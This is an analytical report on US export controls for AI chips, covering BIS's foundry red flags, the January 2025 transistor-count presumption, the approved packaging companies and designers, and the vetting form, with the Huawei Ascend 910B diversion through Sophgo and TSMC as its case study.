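The foundry can still estimate the highest clock rate the chip could reach, using the switching speed of its transistors and the longest chains of logic in the circuit. Its engineers could then tell that the chip might be able to run at 1.2 gigahertz, but not whether the designer was lying when it claimed 0.6. Honest designers also run chips below their limits to save power, or switch off some of the cores so that they can sell dies with defects. The foundry can therefore get a range of possible TPP values from a layout, and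 for a large AI die that range will often include the threshold.

### What BIS found wrong with the red flag

In January 2025 BIS acknowledged that its red flags and technical guidance had not fully ensured that foundries could tell whether a chip met the 3A090 limits. It gave four reasons.

The 50 billion line was too high, because chips with fewer transistors can meet the performance threshold. For orders below the line, BIS wrote, Red Flag 19 gave foundries no guidance on whether the customer's statements were true. Transistor count is only loosely related to TPP because designers can use transistors for many things. A die that is mostly arithmetic units, with small memories, has more TPP per billion transistors than a more general design. BIS had also published the number, so anyone trying to evade the controls knew what to stay under.

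Packaging could also change the product after it left the foundry. BIS gave the example of a customer who orders a die just below the limits and then hires a packaging company to build it into a product that exceeds them. The 2023 note tells foundries to add up dies that will share a package, but only if they know about the package.

The other two problems, contractual secrecy and the difficulty of judging performance from a design file, can arise even when the foundry does the packaging and testing itself.

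There is little evidence that contracts prohibit foundries from analysing design files. BIS wrote only that they "could", without citing such a contract or estimating how common these terms are. A foundry has to handle the file to make the chip, so a secrecy clause could only restrict what else it does with the file. Such clauses are plausible because TSMC makes chips for direct competitors such as Nvidia and AMD. But the foundry agrees to these terms itself, and if it needs permission to check designs for export control, it can ask for that in the next contract.

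The secrecy problem also undermines BIS's 2023 method. In its technical note, BIS directed foundries to the layout file for borderline cases, but fifteen months later it recognised that some foundries might not be allowed to analyse that file. The presumption BIS introduced in January 2025 depends instead on the node, which the foundry can verify immediately, and on a lower threshold of 30 billion transistors, which the foundry and the packaging company can check between them.

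### The Ascend 910B against the limits

The same calculations work for the die that TSMC made for Sophgo, although some of the inputs are uncertain. Tom's Hardware gives the 910B's compute die as 21.32 by 31.22 millimetres, or 665.61 square millimetres. It believed SMIC had made that die, but Huawei has used dies from both SMIC and TSMC. Epoch AI gives almost the same area for the 910C's dies, which TSMC also supplied, so the figure is probably right for TSMC's version.

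The speed is less certain. EvoKernel Specs' *昇腾 910B* ("Ascend 910B"), a page on a third-party chip-specification site, lists 320 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which it labels as the manufacturer's claim, and 640 trillion at 8 bits. The page also lists 32 cores, while the die photograph appears to show 25, so its data may be partly wrong. The speeds count multiplication and addition separately, so they already include the factor of 2 in the TPP formula. Both speeds give a TPP of 5,120 (320 × 16 or 640 × 8).

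A die of this size needs 75.1 million transistors per square millimetre to reach 50 billion. An often-quoted estimate for the densest circuits on TSMC's 7 nm process is about 91 million per square millimetre, but real AI processors are less dense. Nvidia says its A100, which TSMC makes on a 7 nm process, has 54.2 billion transistors on 826 square millimetres, or about 65.6 million per square millimetre.

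| Measure for one 910B die | Calculation | Result | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 320 × 16 | 5,120 | 4,800 |
| Performance density | 5,120 ÷ 665.61 | 7.7 | 5.92, if TPP is at least 1,600 |
| Transistors at the node's highest density | 91 million × 665.61 | about 61 billion | more than 50 billion |
| Transistors at the A100's density | 65.6 million × 665.61 | about 44 billion | more than 50 billion |

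On these figures the die falls under 3A090.a by both routes. It exceeds the TPP limit by only 7 per cent, a small margin given the quality of the source, but the density route leaves more room for error. The die would fall below the density limit only if its true speed were under about 246 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, 23 per cent less than the listed figure. Including a second die in the area would not change the result. The original Ascend 910 had a separate 168-square-millimetre input/output die, according to TechInsights, and if the 910B had one of the same size, and all of it counted, the density would still be 6.1.

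These thresholds have applied since 17 November 2023. The October 2022 version covered only chips that also had fast connections to other chips, so the calculation does not show whether the dies TSMC made before 17 November 2023 needed a licence because of their performance. Either way, TSMC could not lawfully make them for Huawei.

Whether Red Flag 19 covered the die is less clear, because the two counting methods in the technical note probably give different answers. The quick estimate is about 61 billion transistors, which would have required TSMC to look more closely. A count from the layout would probably have been nearer 44 billion, and TSMC could then have concluded in good faith that the red flag did not apply. In that case, the most important diversion of AI chips to date involved a die that exceeded the performance limits but fell below the transistor threshold BIS had set to catch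 it. The count could have been above the threshold if the design was denser than the A100, but nobody outside the companies involved is known to have counted.

Packaging makes this worse. A 910C contains two of these dies, so at the A100's density it has about 87 billion transistors, well above the threshold. But the foundry was supposed to add the dies together only if it knew they would share a package, and Huawei could choose between the two products long after the wafers had left Taiwan.

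### Whether TSMC could have found out

A foundry doesn't need the exact TPP to become suspicious. TSMC could have compared what Sophgo declared with other chips it was making. Sophgo's figures are not public, but TSMC would have had no basis for accepting the order without a licence unless they put the chip outside the controls. For a 665.61-square-millimetre data-centre die to fall outside both paragraphs, a designer has to claim less than about 133 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, a performance density below 3.2. Nvidia's A100, launched in 2020, performs 312 trillion on 826 square millimetres, a density of 6.0. Sophgo would therefore have been paying for a very large AI die that did about half as much work per square millimetre as a three-year-old product from the same foundry.

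Such a figure could have an innocent explanation. Sophgo could have been a less capable designer than Nvidia, or it could have slowed the chip down on purpose to comply with US rules, as Nvidia did with the H20, which also combines a large die with HBM. The controls had given every law-abiding Chinese designer a reason to order chips just below the limits, so a false declaration looked ordinary.

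Sophgo could also have claimed the exemption for chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are not meant for data centres, which would have been less conspicuous. The 910B would have appeared to qualify if Sophgo had understated its speed by a little over 6 per cent and lied about its purpose. Comparing the chip with the A100 would not have exposed such a small lie about its speed, but TSMC could have asked what product outside a data centre needs a die this large with HBM interfaces.

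A foundry can also compare a new design with earlier ones, whatever the chip's performance. In August 2022, before TSMC began making the dies, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) published advice for foundries on customers who order on behalf of companies on the Entity List. The advice treated a new customer's design as a red flag if the foundry had received similar designs from a listed company. It recommended that foundries consider checking incoming layout files against their library of earlier ones for any that matched or approximated a listed company's design. TSMC's library should have included Huawei's original Ascend 910.

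This advice suited the Sophgo case well, but following it might not have been enough. The 910B's die is 46 per cent larger than the original 910's (456.25 square millimetres) and has fewer cores, of a newer type. These differences make it unlikely that Sophgo simply reordered the old compute die, as Tom's Hardware once reported it had. A search for identical files would have found nothing. A search for similar blocks could have found memory interfaces or links between dies that Huawei had reused, unless its engineers had redrawn these too. They would have had to redraw them if they moved the design to a different version of the 7 nm process. It is not known whether TSMC ran such a comparison.

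Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC* went further and argued that Huawei could not possibly pass off such a complex design as an intermediary's own work. But TSMC kept making the die for Sophgo until outsiders found it in a Huawei product, so TSMC either believed that Sophgo had designed it or did not check. A foundry receives a finished layout and does not see how many engineers worked on it or for how long. Sophgo was also a real chip designer, so it was a more believable author of the design than a newly registered shell company would have been.

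TSMC probably could not have proved from the layout that the die exceeded the limits, but it had enough information to demand better evidence than Sophgo's word. It had access to the die's size, the rows of AI cores, the HBM interfaces and the customer's location, and since August 2022 it had been advised to look for Huawei's designs in particular. The difficulty of reading a layout is a fair defence against the accusation that TSMC knew what it was making, but a much weaker one against the accusation that it asked too few questions.

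Patel and colleagues consider the existing customer checks and red flags insufficient. Even a foundry that applied Red Flag 19 carefully would have missed the network switches and data-centre processor that they believe Huawei also got from TSMC. Such chips do not normally use HBM, so they would not trigger the red flag however many transistors they had. A foundry could detect them only by finding out who the customer was working for or by recognising the design.

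### Reasons not to ask

The order gave TSMC only a modest financial reason to ignore warning signs. If the wafers were worth about $500 million, they made up roughly 0.3 per cent of TSMC's combined revenue of about $160 billion in 2023 and 2024. No sensible management would knowingly risk its relations with Washington for that. But the incentive may be stronger for a sales team with a target to meet, or for a compliance officer who would have to hold up an order of tens of thousands of wafers because of a suspicion.

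The foundry's relations with its other customers probably matter more. Competing designers give TSMC their most valuable secrets because they trust it to manufacture their chips and not to study them. If TSMC routinely reverse-engineered layouts, all of them would worry, including the American companies that bring in most of its revenue. Comparing files by computer is less intrusive, since no engineer has to understand either design, but it still means using one customer's confidential file to check another's. Checking designs would also be a lot of work for a company with more than 12,000 products, nearly all of them legitimate.

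The rules also gave foundries a reason not to count transistors. Red Flag 19 depended on what the foundry knew, so one that counted 51 billion transistors had a duty to investigate, but could have said that the red flag did not apply if it had never counted. The doctrine of wilful avoidance limits this defence, but the government would have to show that the foundry deliberately avoided the facts, and a company with thousands of products can plausibly say that it was too busy to check.

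Foundries also fear losing customers to a competitor that asks fewer questions, but this fear is easy to overstate for the most advanced chips. BIS noted in 2025 that only a small number of foundries can make chips in the 3A090.a class, so a designer who dislikes TSMC's questions has few alternatives. TSMC could have insisted on the right to check designs without losing many orders. It would still have been the first to impose the delay and the loss of secrecy on its customers, and a foundry risks much less by asking if the law requires its competitors to ask too.

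## The January 2025 presumption and the transistor count

In January 2025, BIS gave every foundry that legal duty and reversed the burden of proof. Until then, a foundry could ship an advanced chip unless something gave it reason to doubt the customer's figures. Since 31 January 2025, when compliance became mandatory, it has had to treat the chip as a controlled AI processor unless a source BIS accepts shows otherwise. BIS explained that foundries could not classify a chip by "solely relying on the attestation of the end user". The regulation omits the word "solely", which makes it stricter than this explanation. A customer's statement about performance now counts only if the customer is a designer BIS accepts.

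The change also removed the advantage of not counting transistors, because a foundry without a count may now have to apply for a licence. Red Flag 19 stayed in force with its threshold of 50 billion transistors, because the January rule did not amend the guidance that contains it.

### What the foundry has to presume

A note to entry 3A090.a requires foundries to presume that certain logic chips meet the entry's limits and that their designers intend or market them for data centres. The presumption covers all logic chips made at the 16/14 nm node or below, and any other logic chips with non-planar transistors. BIS defines the 16/14 nm node by a chart in a 2016 industry roadmap.

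*BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for Front-End Fabricators*, a note by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, points out that the presumption about data centres matters because there is an exclusion for weaker chips meant for other uses, which Sophgo could have claimed for the 910B. A foundry can no longer rely on such a claim from a designer that BIS has not accepted.

Only foundries and packaging companies have to apply the presumption, and they need a licence only where a chip that actually falls under 3A090.a would need one. In January 2025 BIS intended to require a licence for those chips worldwide, but its table of licence requirements instead applied the worldwide rule to the whole entry "except 3A090.a". BIS corrected the table in February. Now that BIS has dropped the worldwide requirement, the presumption matters for exports to the countries and companies that still require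 a licence, above all Chinese ones.

A foundry or packaging company can overcome the presumption in three ways:

- An approved or authorized designer supplies a datasheet or other attestation showing that the chip's TPP and performance density are outside 3A090.a.
- The foundry packages the die itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and attests that the finished package is below a transistor limit.
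- An approved packaging company packages the die and attests that the finished package is below the same limit.

Only the designer's attestation concerns performance. If the foundry or an approved company packages the chip, nobody has to state its total processing performance (TPP).

### Packaging as the checkpoint

The condition concerns where the packaging takes place, because BIS reasoned that a foundry doing its own packaging will know for certain what the finished package contains. BIS did not vet foundries for this purpose, and WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* notes that there is no list of approved ones.

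BIS vetted the packaging companies it approved but set no condition on where their plants could be. Amkor, an American company on the list, has a plant in Shanghai. The Semiconductor Industry Association pointed out in its formal comment on the rule, SIA (2025), that BIS had not specified whether a listed company's subsidiaries were approved too. It asked BIS to accept the parent's attestation for chips packaged at a site in a D:5 country. If the site were in China, the check would take place in the country the controls target, and the parent would be vouching for work done by staff under Chinese jurisdiction. BIS had refused to list Chinese-owned packaging companies because they could face "significant pressure" to give false information, and a Western company's Chinese plant could face some of the same pressure.

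The limit for the finished package is 30 billion transistors. For packages without HBM, it rises to 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029 or later. The regulation sets no separate limit for 2028, so on a literal reading the limit returns to 30 billion that year. BIS probably meant the 35 billion limit to last two years, but it repeated the wording in the February correction. BIS gave no reason for the increases, but ordinary processors gain transistors with each generation, so a fixed limit would catch more of them every year.

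Another, more confusing slip is in the regulation's paragraph on chips that nobody has vouched for, where foundries are to presume that a package is controlled if its transistor count is "below" the limits. BIS's preamble uses the word "exceeding", which is the only reading that fits the rest of the note. But the preamble is unreliable elsewhere. It suggests at one point that processing by an approved packaging company is enough to overcome the presumption, whereas the regulation also requires that company to attest to the count.

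### Counting to 30 billion

BIS kept the counting method it had introduced with Red Flag 19:

**Approximated transistor count of a die = transistor density of the node × die area**

**Count for the package = the sum for all its advanced logic dies**

The density is the number of transistors that the process can fit on a square millimetre, not the number the designer put there. HBM stacks and logic dies from older, planar processes add nothing to the count. In borderline cases, a count from the layout file can replace this quick method.

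The note contains no table of densities, so outsiders rely on estimates of what each foundry knows about its own processes. Commonly quoted figures for the densest circuits on TSMC's processes are about 29 million transistors per square millimetre at 16 nm, 91 million at 7 nm and 138 million at 5 nm. Finished processors are less dense, as Nvidia's published figures show for its P100 (16 nm), A100 (7 nm) and H100 (a 5 nm-class process) AI chips.

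| Node | Highest density, millions per mm² | Area at which a die reaches 30 billion | Density of Nvidia's chip, millions per mm² | Area at which a die of that density reaches 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 nm | 29 | about 1,030 mm² | 25.1 | about 1,200 mm² |
| 7 nm | 91 | 330 mm² | 65.6 | 457 mm² |
| 5 nm | 138 | 217 mm² | 98.3 | 305 mm² |

The 5 nm density estimate is the least certain. An earlier estimate of about 171 million transistors per square millimetre would lower the area needed for 30 billion transistors to 175 square millimetres. At 16 nm the exact density hardly matters, because both estimated areas exceed 858 square millimetres, the most that one exposure can print. So an ordinary 16 nm die cannot hold 30 billion transistors, but two large ones in the same package can.

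This calculation explains why BIS preferred the node and the transistor count to performance. The foundry chose the process and can measure the die, so it can estimate the transistor count without the customer's datasheet or permission to analyse the design file. The estimate does not use the clock rate or the customer's account of what the chip does, so the customer cannot lower it by lying about the chip's function.

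### The Ascend die under the new limit

The Ascend 910B's compute die would have about 61 billion transistors at the node's highest density, or 44 billion at the A100's density. Both estimates are well above the new limit.

The die could still pass if Huawei had packed its transistors much less densely than Nvidia did in the A100, at below 45 million per square millimetre, which would keep the count under 30 billion. This is possible for an AI processor at 7 nm. Google reports that its TPU v4, an AI chip from 2020, has 22 billion transistors on a die of just under 600 square millimetres, or roughly 37 million per square millimetre. An Ascend die with that density would have about 25 billion. A packaging company could then truthfully attest to a count below the limit if it used the layout instead of the quick method. BIS reserves layout counts for "edge cases" but does not define the term,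 and it is doubtful that a die with a quick estimate of 61 billion qualifies. Even at Google's density, the two dies in a 910C would together have about 49 billion transistors, which exceeds the limit.

The packaging requirement would probably have been a bigger obstacle for Huawei than the transistor count. Because Sophgo is a Chinese company, TSMC could not have relied on its word about the chip. TSMC would have had to package the dies, send them to an approved packaging company, or apply for a licence. Huawei needed bare dies to combine with its own stock of HBM. Under the new rule, it would have had to send that memory to TSMC or an approved packaging company to be mounted beside an AI die under Sophgo's name, and whichever company did the work would have seen what the product was.

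### Ordinary chips caught by the presumption

The presumption covers many chips that have nothing to do with AI training. A television chip of 60 square millimetres made at 16 nm has at most 1.7 billion transistors, but it initially falls under the same presumption as Nvidia's most powerful processor. Its maker can ship it without a licence once TSMC or an approved company has packaged it and attested to the transistor count. Many larger consumer chips also qualify. For example, the Chinese company Xiaomi says its XRING O1, a 3 nm phone processor launched in 2025, has 19 billion transistors.

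BIS evidently expected these routes to handle nearly all of the trade, because it estimated that the rule would add only 375 licence applications a year, while TSMC makes thousands of products. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), an article in the South Korean trade paper Electronic Times, reports that smaller designers without approved status mainly used the packaging routes. Without those routes, the presumption also stops harmless chips. After BIS closed the routes to Chinese designers in November 2026, Morales reported that the new controls threatened chips for phones, televisions and cars.

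A chip can also exceed 30 billion transistors without being useful for training AI. Apple says its M3 Max laptop processor has 92 billion, but the chip's performance is far below the 3A090.a limits. Apple is an approved designer, so it can attest to the chip's performance instead of meeting the transistor limit. A company that is not an approved designer would need a licence for a similar processor wherever 3A090.a chips need one, even though BIS has no security reason to control the chip.

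In its comment, the SIA asked BIS to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, and suggested that BIS could limit this to chips without HBM or an equivalent capability such as die-to-die connections. The exemption seems safe. A 5 nm die with 10 billion transistors would measure about 72 square millimetres by the quick method. Even at the H100's performance density of about 19.4, it would have a TPP of about 1,400, below every threshold in 3A090. The exemption would also have spared most small designers the paperwork. Morrison Foerster's list of the November 2026 changes does not include the exemption.

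The association also wanted relief for prototypes. Several designers often share one wafer to test their circuits, and each receives a few hundred dies, usually unpackaged, so neither packaging route fits them well. The association asked BIS to exempt these wafers completely or, failing that, to exempt up to 600 bare dies or 10 wafers per production run for each end user. Six hundred dies are about 0.03 per cent of the two million that reached Huawei, so the risk from one run is small. The 10-wafer limit is looser, because ten wafers can hold many more than 600 dies if one customer takes up most of the space. A customer could also order repeatedly or under several names, so BIS would need a yearly limit too.

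The third request was for test chips that a foundry makes to check its own process, sends out for packaging and then takes back. There is little reason to refuse this request, because the foundry is both the designer and the final recipient, so there are no customer claims to check.

### AI chips that pass the count

BIS wrote that a package below the limit is "very unlikely" to be an advanced AI chip. The published specifications of real processors make this doubtful. The table also includes a hypothetical chip, a 5 nm die of 210 square millimetres with the same performance per square millimetre as Nvidia's H100.

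| Chip | Transistors | TPP | Performance density | In 3A090.a on performance | Below 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia V100 (12 nm) | 21.1 billion | 2,000 | 2.5 | No | Yes |
| Google TPU v4 (7 nm) | 22 billion | 4,400 | at least 7.3 | Yes | Yes, if counted from the layout |
| Nvidia A100 (7 nm) | 54.2 billion | 4,992 | 6.0 | Yes | No |
| Invented 5 nm chip | 29 billion by the quick method | about 4,100 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |

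OpenAI trained GPT-3, its main 2020 language model, on V100s. The V100 is useful for AI but falls below the performance limits too, so BIS has chosen not to control it. The TPU v4, which carries HBM, is a more serious counterexample. Google used 6,144 of these chips to train PaLM, its largest language model of 2022. Google is an approved designer and does not need the packaging routes, but an unlisted company could order a chip with the same proportions.

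The invented chip passes even the quick method. Its real performance would be somewhat lower than in the table, because memory interfaces and other fixed parts take up more of a small die. But it could lose more than half of its speed and still belong in 3A090.a, which requires a TPP of only 1,600 at such a high performance density. Designing it would take considerable skill. The A100 has a TPP of about 92 per billion transistors, against almost 200 for the H100. A designer as efficient as Nvidia was in 2020 would produce a chip much closer to what BIS had in mind. Even so, an A100 scaled down to 29 billion transistors would have a TPP of about 2,700 and the same performance density of 6.0, just enough for 3A090.a.

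The presumption does not change which chips the law controls. A chip that exceeds the performance limits still belongs in 3A090.a and needs a licence for China, even if someone has truthfully attested to its low transistor count. But neither packaging route requires anyone to work out the chip's performance. The designer of the hypothetical chip would not have to lie to the foundry or the packaging company about the count, whereas Sophgo's customer figures would have had to be false for the 910B to look harmless.

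### Combining small chips after delivery

The count includes the transistors on all the advanced logic dies in one package, so a designer can't get around the limit by ordering small dies and having an approved company join them into a large processor. Two of the invented chips would have 58 billion transistors and fail if they shared a package, but each would pass in its own package. The buyer could then put the separately packaged chips on the same circuit board, and four of them would have slightly more total TPP than an H100.

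Separately packaged chips would be a poor substitute in other ways. Data moves more slowly between packages than inside one, moving it takes more energy, and each package needs its own memory. But developers already train large AI models on thousands of separately packaged processors, so these drawbacks would not prevent training. A Chinese buyer who cannot get an H100 may accept them.

The performance density limit still covers each of the four chips, however small. The transistor count has no equivalent test, so it reopens a gap that the performance limits had closed. BIS could narrow this gap by requiring a performance attestation for any package that contains HBM, whatever its transistor count. This would affect few consumer products, since they rarely contain HBM, but BIS would again rely on a figure that is hard to verify.

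According to 이, concern about splitting also influenced the November 2026 rule. 이 describes closing the packaging routes as a measure against Chinese-funded front companies in Southeast Asia that keep each chip's transistor count below the limit and order from Korean or Taiwanese foundries. The article names no company that did this, but the calculation above shows that the method would at least work technically.

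### From the customer's word to the packaging company's

BIS still relies on attestation, but a packaging company now signs a statement about the number of transistors in place of the customer's statement about speed. This is an improvement because the packaging company is not the one that wants the chip, and its statement is easier to disprove. A laboratory can open the finished product, identify the node, measure the dies and calculate the maximum count. A statement about speed is harder to disprove because, if the chip runs faster than declared, its designer can say that the buyer raised the clock rate.

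However, the packaging company has only part of the information needed to attest to the transistor count. It knows how many dies will go into the package and whether there will be HBM, while the foundry knows the density of the process and the contents of the layout. BIS said the two can verify the count "through communication". In practice, the foundry supplies most of the data and the packaging company signs it and sends it back. The SIA also complained that a packaging company cannot attest accurately without technical details from the foundry.

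The packaging company must also sign the attestation before the foundry ships the wafers, when the package is still only planned. The association asked BIS to drop this early attestation when the wafers are going to an approved company. That would be reasonable, because the packaging company is itself subject to the presumption and cannot send the finished chips on without overcoming it. BIS could therefore ask for one attestation at the end, based on the actual product. The current rule does not state what happens if the designer changes the plan after the wafers have arrived. A careful packaging company would count the transistors again, but BIS does not explicitly require it to.

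BIS also does not routinely see these attestations. The regulation requires regular reports only on authorized designers, although ArentFox Schiff states in its note that all three routes involve reporting to BIS. BIS reserved the right to require reports for the packaging routes later. It therefore has no regular record of which unlisted designers ordered what, and would have trouble noticing a company that ordered enough small chips to build a supercomputer.

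### The 24 approved packaging companies

BIS compiled the first list without requiring companies to apply. It looked for packaging companies that already handled advanced logic chips and were headquartered outside Macau and the D:5 countries. It then vetted them case by case with other US agencies, using public sources and information held by the government. The agencies considered each company's record of complying with export controls, its ownership, its trade in chips and its ability to prevent diversion.

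Nine of the 24 companies are Taiwanese, six South Korean and five American. The list includes ASE and Amkor, the two largest independent packaging companies, as well as TSMC, Samsung, Intel and smaller specialists. KESM is based in Malaysia, HT Micron in Brazil, and Fabrinet does most of its manufacturing in Thailand. In November 2026, BIS named all three countries as having a higher than normal risk of diversion. An honest attestation about a package therefore gives no assurance about where the package goes next, though a country's diversion risk does not make the companies there untrustworthy.

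JCET, one of the world's largest chip packaging companies, cannot qualify because it is headquartered in China. Its plants in Singapore and South Korea cannot qualify either, because BIS also excludes companies whose ultimate parent is Chinese.

Some of the listed companies may not be able to give the attestation. Ardentec and KESM, for example, are known mainly for testing chips. The SIA therefore asked BIS to list only designers and companies that do packaging or assembly. The regulation already requires the approved company to have packaged the chip, so listing a test company has little practical effect. But it suggests that BIS looked more closely at whether the companies were trustworthy than at whether they could do this particular job.

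Later applicants have to meet more explicit conditions. They must describe their ownership and the chips they expect to handle, certify that they will follow the rules, keep records and agree to on-site reviews by US officials. BIS promised "supplemental outreach" to the original companies but did not require them to sign the same commitments to be listed. BIS can suspend or remove any company from the list.

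That threat is the main reason for a packaging company to be honest. A company that lost its approved status could no longer vouch for chips from unlisted designers, and foundries would have to send those wafers elsewhere. ASE or Amkor would be very foolish to risk its whole business for the packaging fee on one dishonest order, when the processors would go to the designer or its hidden customer.

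The temptation is greater for a small company with unused capacity, because one AI customer might provide a large share of its revenue. The designer also chooses and pays the packaging company, so one known for asking awkward questions could lose orders to another on the list. The list has 24 companies, and even if not all of them can do every job, a designer has more options than it has among foundries when looking for the one that asks the fewest questions.

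## The vetting of chip designers

If BIS accepts a designer's word about its chips, the designer does not need a packaging company to vouch for them. Once the designer attests that a chip's performance is below the 3A090.a limits, the foundry can ship it as a chip outside 3A090.a, regardless of its transistor count or who packages it.

BIS gave two kinds of designer this privilege in January 2025. Approved designers are companies that the US government has vetted and listed by name. Authorized designers are not on the list, but they qualify temporarily because of where they and their parent companies are based, as long as the foundry reports on them to BIS.

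### The 33 approved designers

BIS and the other agencies on its End-User Review Committee chose the first 33 approved designers themselves. Twenty-six are American, counting the US subsidiary of the British arms maker BAE Systems. They include Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Broadcom, as well as five defence and aerospace contractors and cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft that design chips for their own data centres. The other seven are Infineon, NXP, Nokia, Sony, MediaTek, Realtek and "Mitsubishi Group", which is a group of separate Japanese companies, not a single firm that could sign an attestation. None of the 33 is South Korean. Samsung designs its own phone processors but appears only on the list of packaging companies.

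The criteria favoured established companies. The committee considered each designer's compliance record and ownership, as it did for packaging companies, and whether the designer had a long history of buying advanced chips, which a start-up cannot have. For later applicants, it may also consider their home country's export controls, their relationships with US and foreign companies, and whether officials should inspect them before approval. A start-up can apply if it has credible plans to design chips.

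Applicants must describe their owners, subsidiaries and joint ventures, and any business or corporate ties to governments or armed forces. They must also list the advanced chips they expect to design, with performance figures and known end uses. The regulation does not require applicants to plan a 3A090.a chip, although BIS describes them in its preamble as designers that plan to produce at least one. Such a requirement would make little sense, because the attestation is useful to designers whose chips fall outside 3A090.a.

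A company cannot join the list if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country such as China. As with packaging companies, BIS's reason was that such firms could come under pressure to give foundries false information. The argument is stronger for designers because they order the chips. An approved company must promptly report any important change to what it told BIS, and must ask BIS to modify its listing if someone else takes control of it. Otherwise, a Chinese buyer could acquire a small approved designer along with its status.

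Approved or authorized status also helps with chips that do belong in 3A090.a. The Advanced Compute Manufacturing exception lets companies ship these chips without a licence to private firms outside Macau and the D:5 countries for development, production or storage, but only if an approved or authorized designer designed them. According to Morrison Foerster, the exception survived the repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule, so TSMC should still be able to use it to send an AI die to a packaging plant in Malaysia, a shipment that now needs a licence or an exception.

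### Why BIS accepts their figures

BIS reasoned that government-vetted companies with a strong record of complying with export controls are likely to report their chips' performance accurately. A company like Nvidia or Qualcomm would also risk losing access to foundries, and therefore nearly its whole business, by disguising the performance of one chip. Customers and reviewers provide a further check by measuring the speed of chips on open sale. That check doesn't cover chips that a company like Boeing or Amazon uses only in its own equipment, but such a company gains little by understating the performance of a chip it isn't selling.

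A good reputation does not guarantee compliance. Seagate and Applied Materials, which paid BIS's two largest penalties, are both long-established American companies. But neither case depended on false performance figures. Large companies are more often tempted to interpret the rules loosely than to falsify a datasheet.

The January rule also leaves open who counts as the designer, since it defines "front-end fabricator" and "OSAT" but not "integrated circuit designer". Broadcom, Marvell and MediaTek, all on the approved list, also design chips to order for other companies, and the client may supply much of the circuit. If the approved company's attestation is enough for such a chip, the foundry may never have to examine the client, even if BIS hasn't approved it.

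### Authorized designers

Far more companies design chips than BIS could vet in January 2025. BIS therefore accepted any designer that met three conditions:

- It has its headquarters in Taiwan or in a country in Group A:1 or A:5.
- It is not located in Macau or a D:5 country, and its ultimate parent does not have its headquarters there.
- It has agreed to give the foundry the information that the foundry must report to BIS.

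Groups A:1 and A:5 overlap and consist mainly of the United States' partners in international export-control agreements, such as Japan, South Korea and Germany. Singapore and Malaysia are in neither group. Until the cut-off date, now 31 December 2026, a designer that meets the conditions does not have to apply, and BIS does not have to rule on it.

BIS argued that these places share the US interest in preventing diversion and can control sensitive goods themselves, so companies there are less likely to lie to a foundry. It also had a commercial reason. Designers in these places account for the vast majority of foundries' revenue, so requiring all of them to get approval first would have delayed most of the world's advanced chips.

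The location test is a reasonable way to sort a large number of companies, but it is weak evidence about any one of them. A company founded last month in Taipei by people working for a Chinese buyer passes as easily as one that has designed chips for thirty years, and its attestation of TPP then counts as much as Nvidia's. BIS thus accepts the unchecked word of companies that pass, which it had just ruled out for everyone else, and the foundry has to compensate for the missing check with its vetting form.

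### The vetting form

The form contains 21 yes-or-no questions, which BIS worded so that "yes" is always the worrying answer. It also has a column for explaining how each "yes" was resolved. A "yes" does not block the order, but an unresolved one counts as a red flag, and the foundry has to investigate further before proceeding.

Seven questions test whether the company is what it appears to be. The first five ask whether

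- it has no website,
- the website's IP address points to a different region from the company's physical address,
- the country code of its phone number does not match that address,
- its email address does not use the company's own domain, and
- the physical address is invalid.

A "yes" to any of these could mean that the company exists only on paper or is run from China behind a foreign address. The IP address is the weakest clue, because many honest companies rent web servers abroad. The sixth question is whether a supposedly civilian customer shares an address with a military facility. The seventh is whether public company records contradict the customer's account of its business, and it is probably the most useful of the group. BIS gives the example of a supposedly large enterprise with only a few employees. A large AI processor normally takes hundreds of engineers to design, so a company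 with a dozen is probably submitting somebody else's work.

The next three questions concern the Consolidated Screening List, which combines several US lists of restricted parties, including the Entity List. For the first two, the foundry must check the customer's name and address against the list. The address check can catch a new company with an unfamiliar name that operates from a listed company's building. The third question is whether the customer shares senior managers or technical leaders with a listed company, which might reveal a team working for both Huawei and its front. BIS may have written this question with factories in mind, because its example of a technical leader is a process engineer, who usually works in a chip factory rather than a design company.

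Three more questions cover the designer's corporate family and the other parties to the order. The first is whether any parent, subsidiary or ultimate beneficial owner has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. This is broader than the location test, which covers only the designer and its ultimate parent, and many honest designers will have to answer "yes" because they have a subsidiary in China. The second is whether any company in the family matches the screening list, which is particularly useful to know while BIS's rule on affiliates of listed companies remains suspended. The third is whether any other party to the transaction is in China, which could reveal a Chinese packaging plant or buyer behind a foreign designer.

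The remaining eight questions are about the order itself:

| Sign in the order | What it could reveal about a front company |
|---|---|
| The stated end use does not fit the customer's business | The chip is for someone else |
| The quantity is too large for the customer's size | A bigger buyer is paying |
| A freight forwarder is the final destination | The customer is hiding where the chips go next |
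| Several freight forwarders in third countries are involved | The route is meant to be hard to trace |
| The customer refuses to answer questions about end users and end uses | It does not know, or does not want to say |
| Invoices name companies other than the customer | The real buyer has left its name in the paperwork |
| The customer pays more than the market price | The chips are worth more to a buyer who cannot order openly |
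| Uninvolved companies in third countries make the payments | The money comes from the hidden buyer |

The question about overpaying fits the Huawei case well, because a buyer that can afford several times TSMC's price has little reason to bargain. But the foundry would notice only if it received the extra money. If Huawei paid the intermediary separately, the intermediary could order at the normal price.

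The form doesn't specify who must answer its questions. The designer must agree to supply the information, and the foundry must collect it and send it to BIS, so a careless foundry could just pass on the designer's answers. But the foundry can answer most of the 21 questions without relying on the designer. Nine concern things it can look up, such as the website, company records and the screening list, and eight concern its own dealings with the customer. The other four cover shared leadership, Chinese companies in the corporate family, listed companies in that family, and the end use. The foundry will often depend on the designer for these answers, and these questions are among the most likely to expose a company working for Huawei.

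Sophgo could never have been an authorized designer, because it is Chinese. If the form had been applied to it anyway, its Chinese headquarters would have raised a flag, and the tens of thousands of wafers might have raised another. The questions about websites, phone numbers and addresses would probably have turned up nothing. They are good at finding hastily registered shell companies, but a working chip designer acting as a front for someone else can answer them truthfully.

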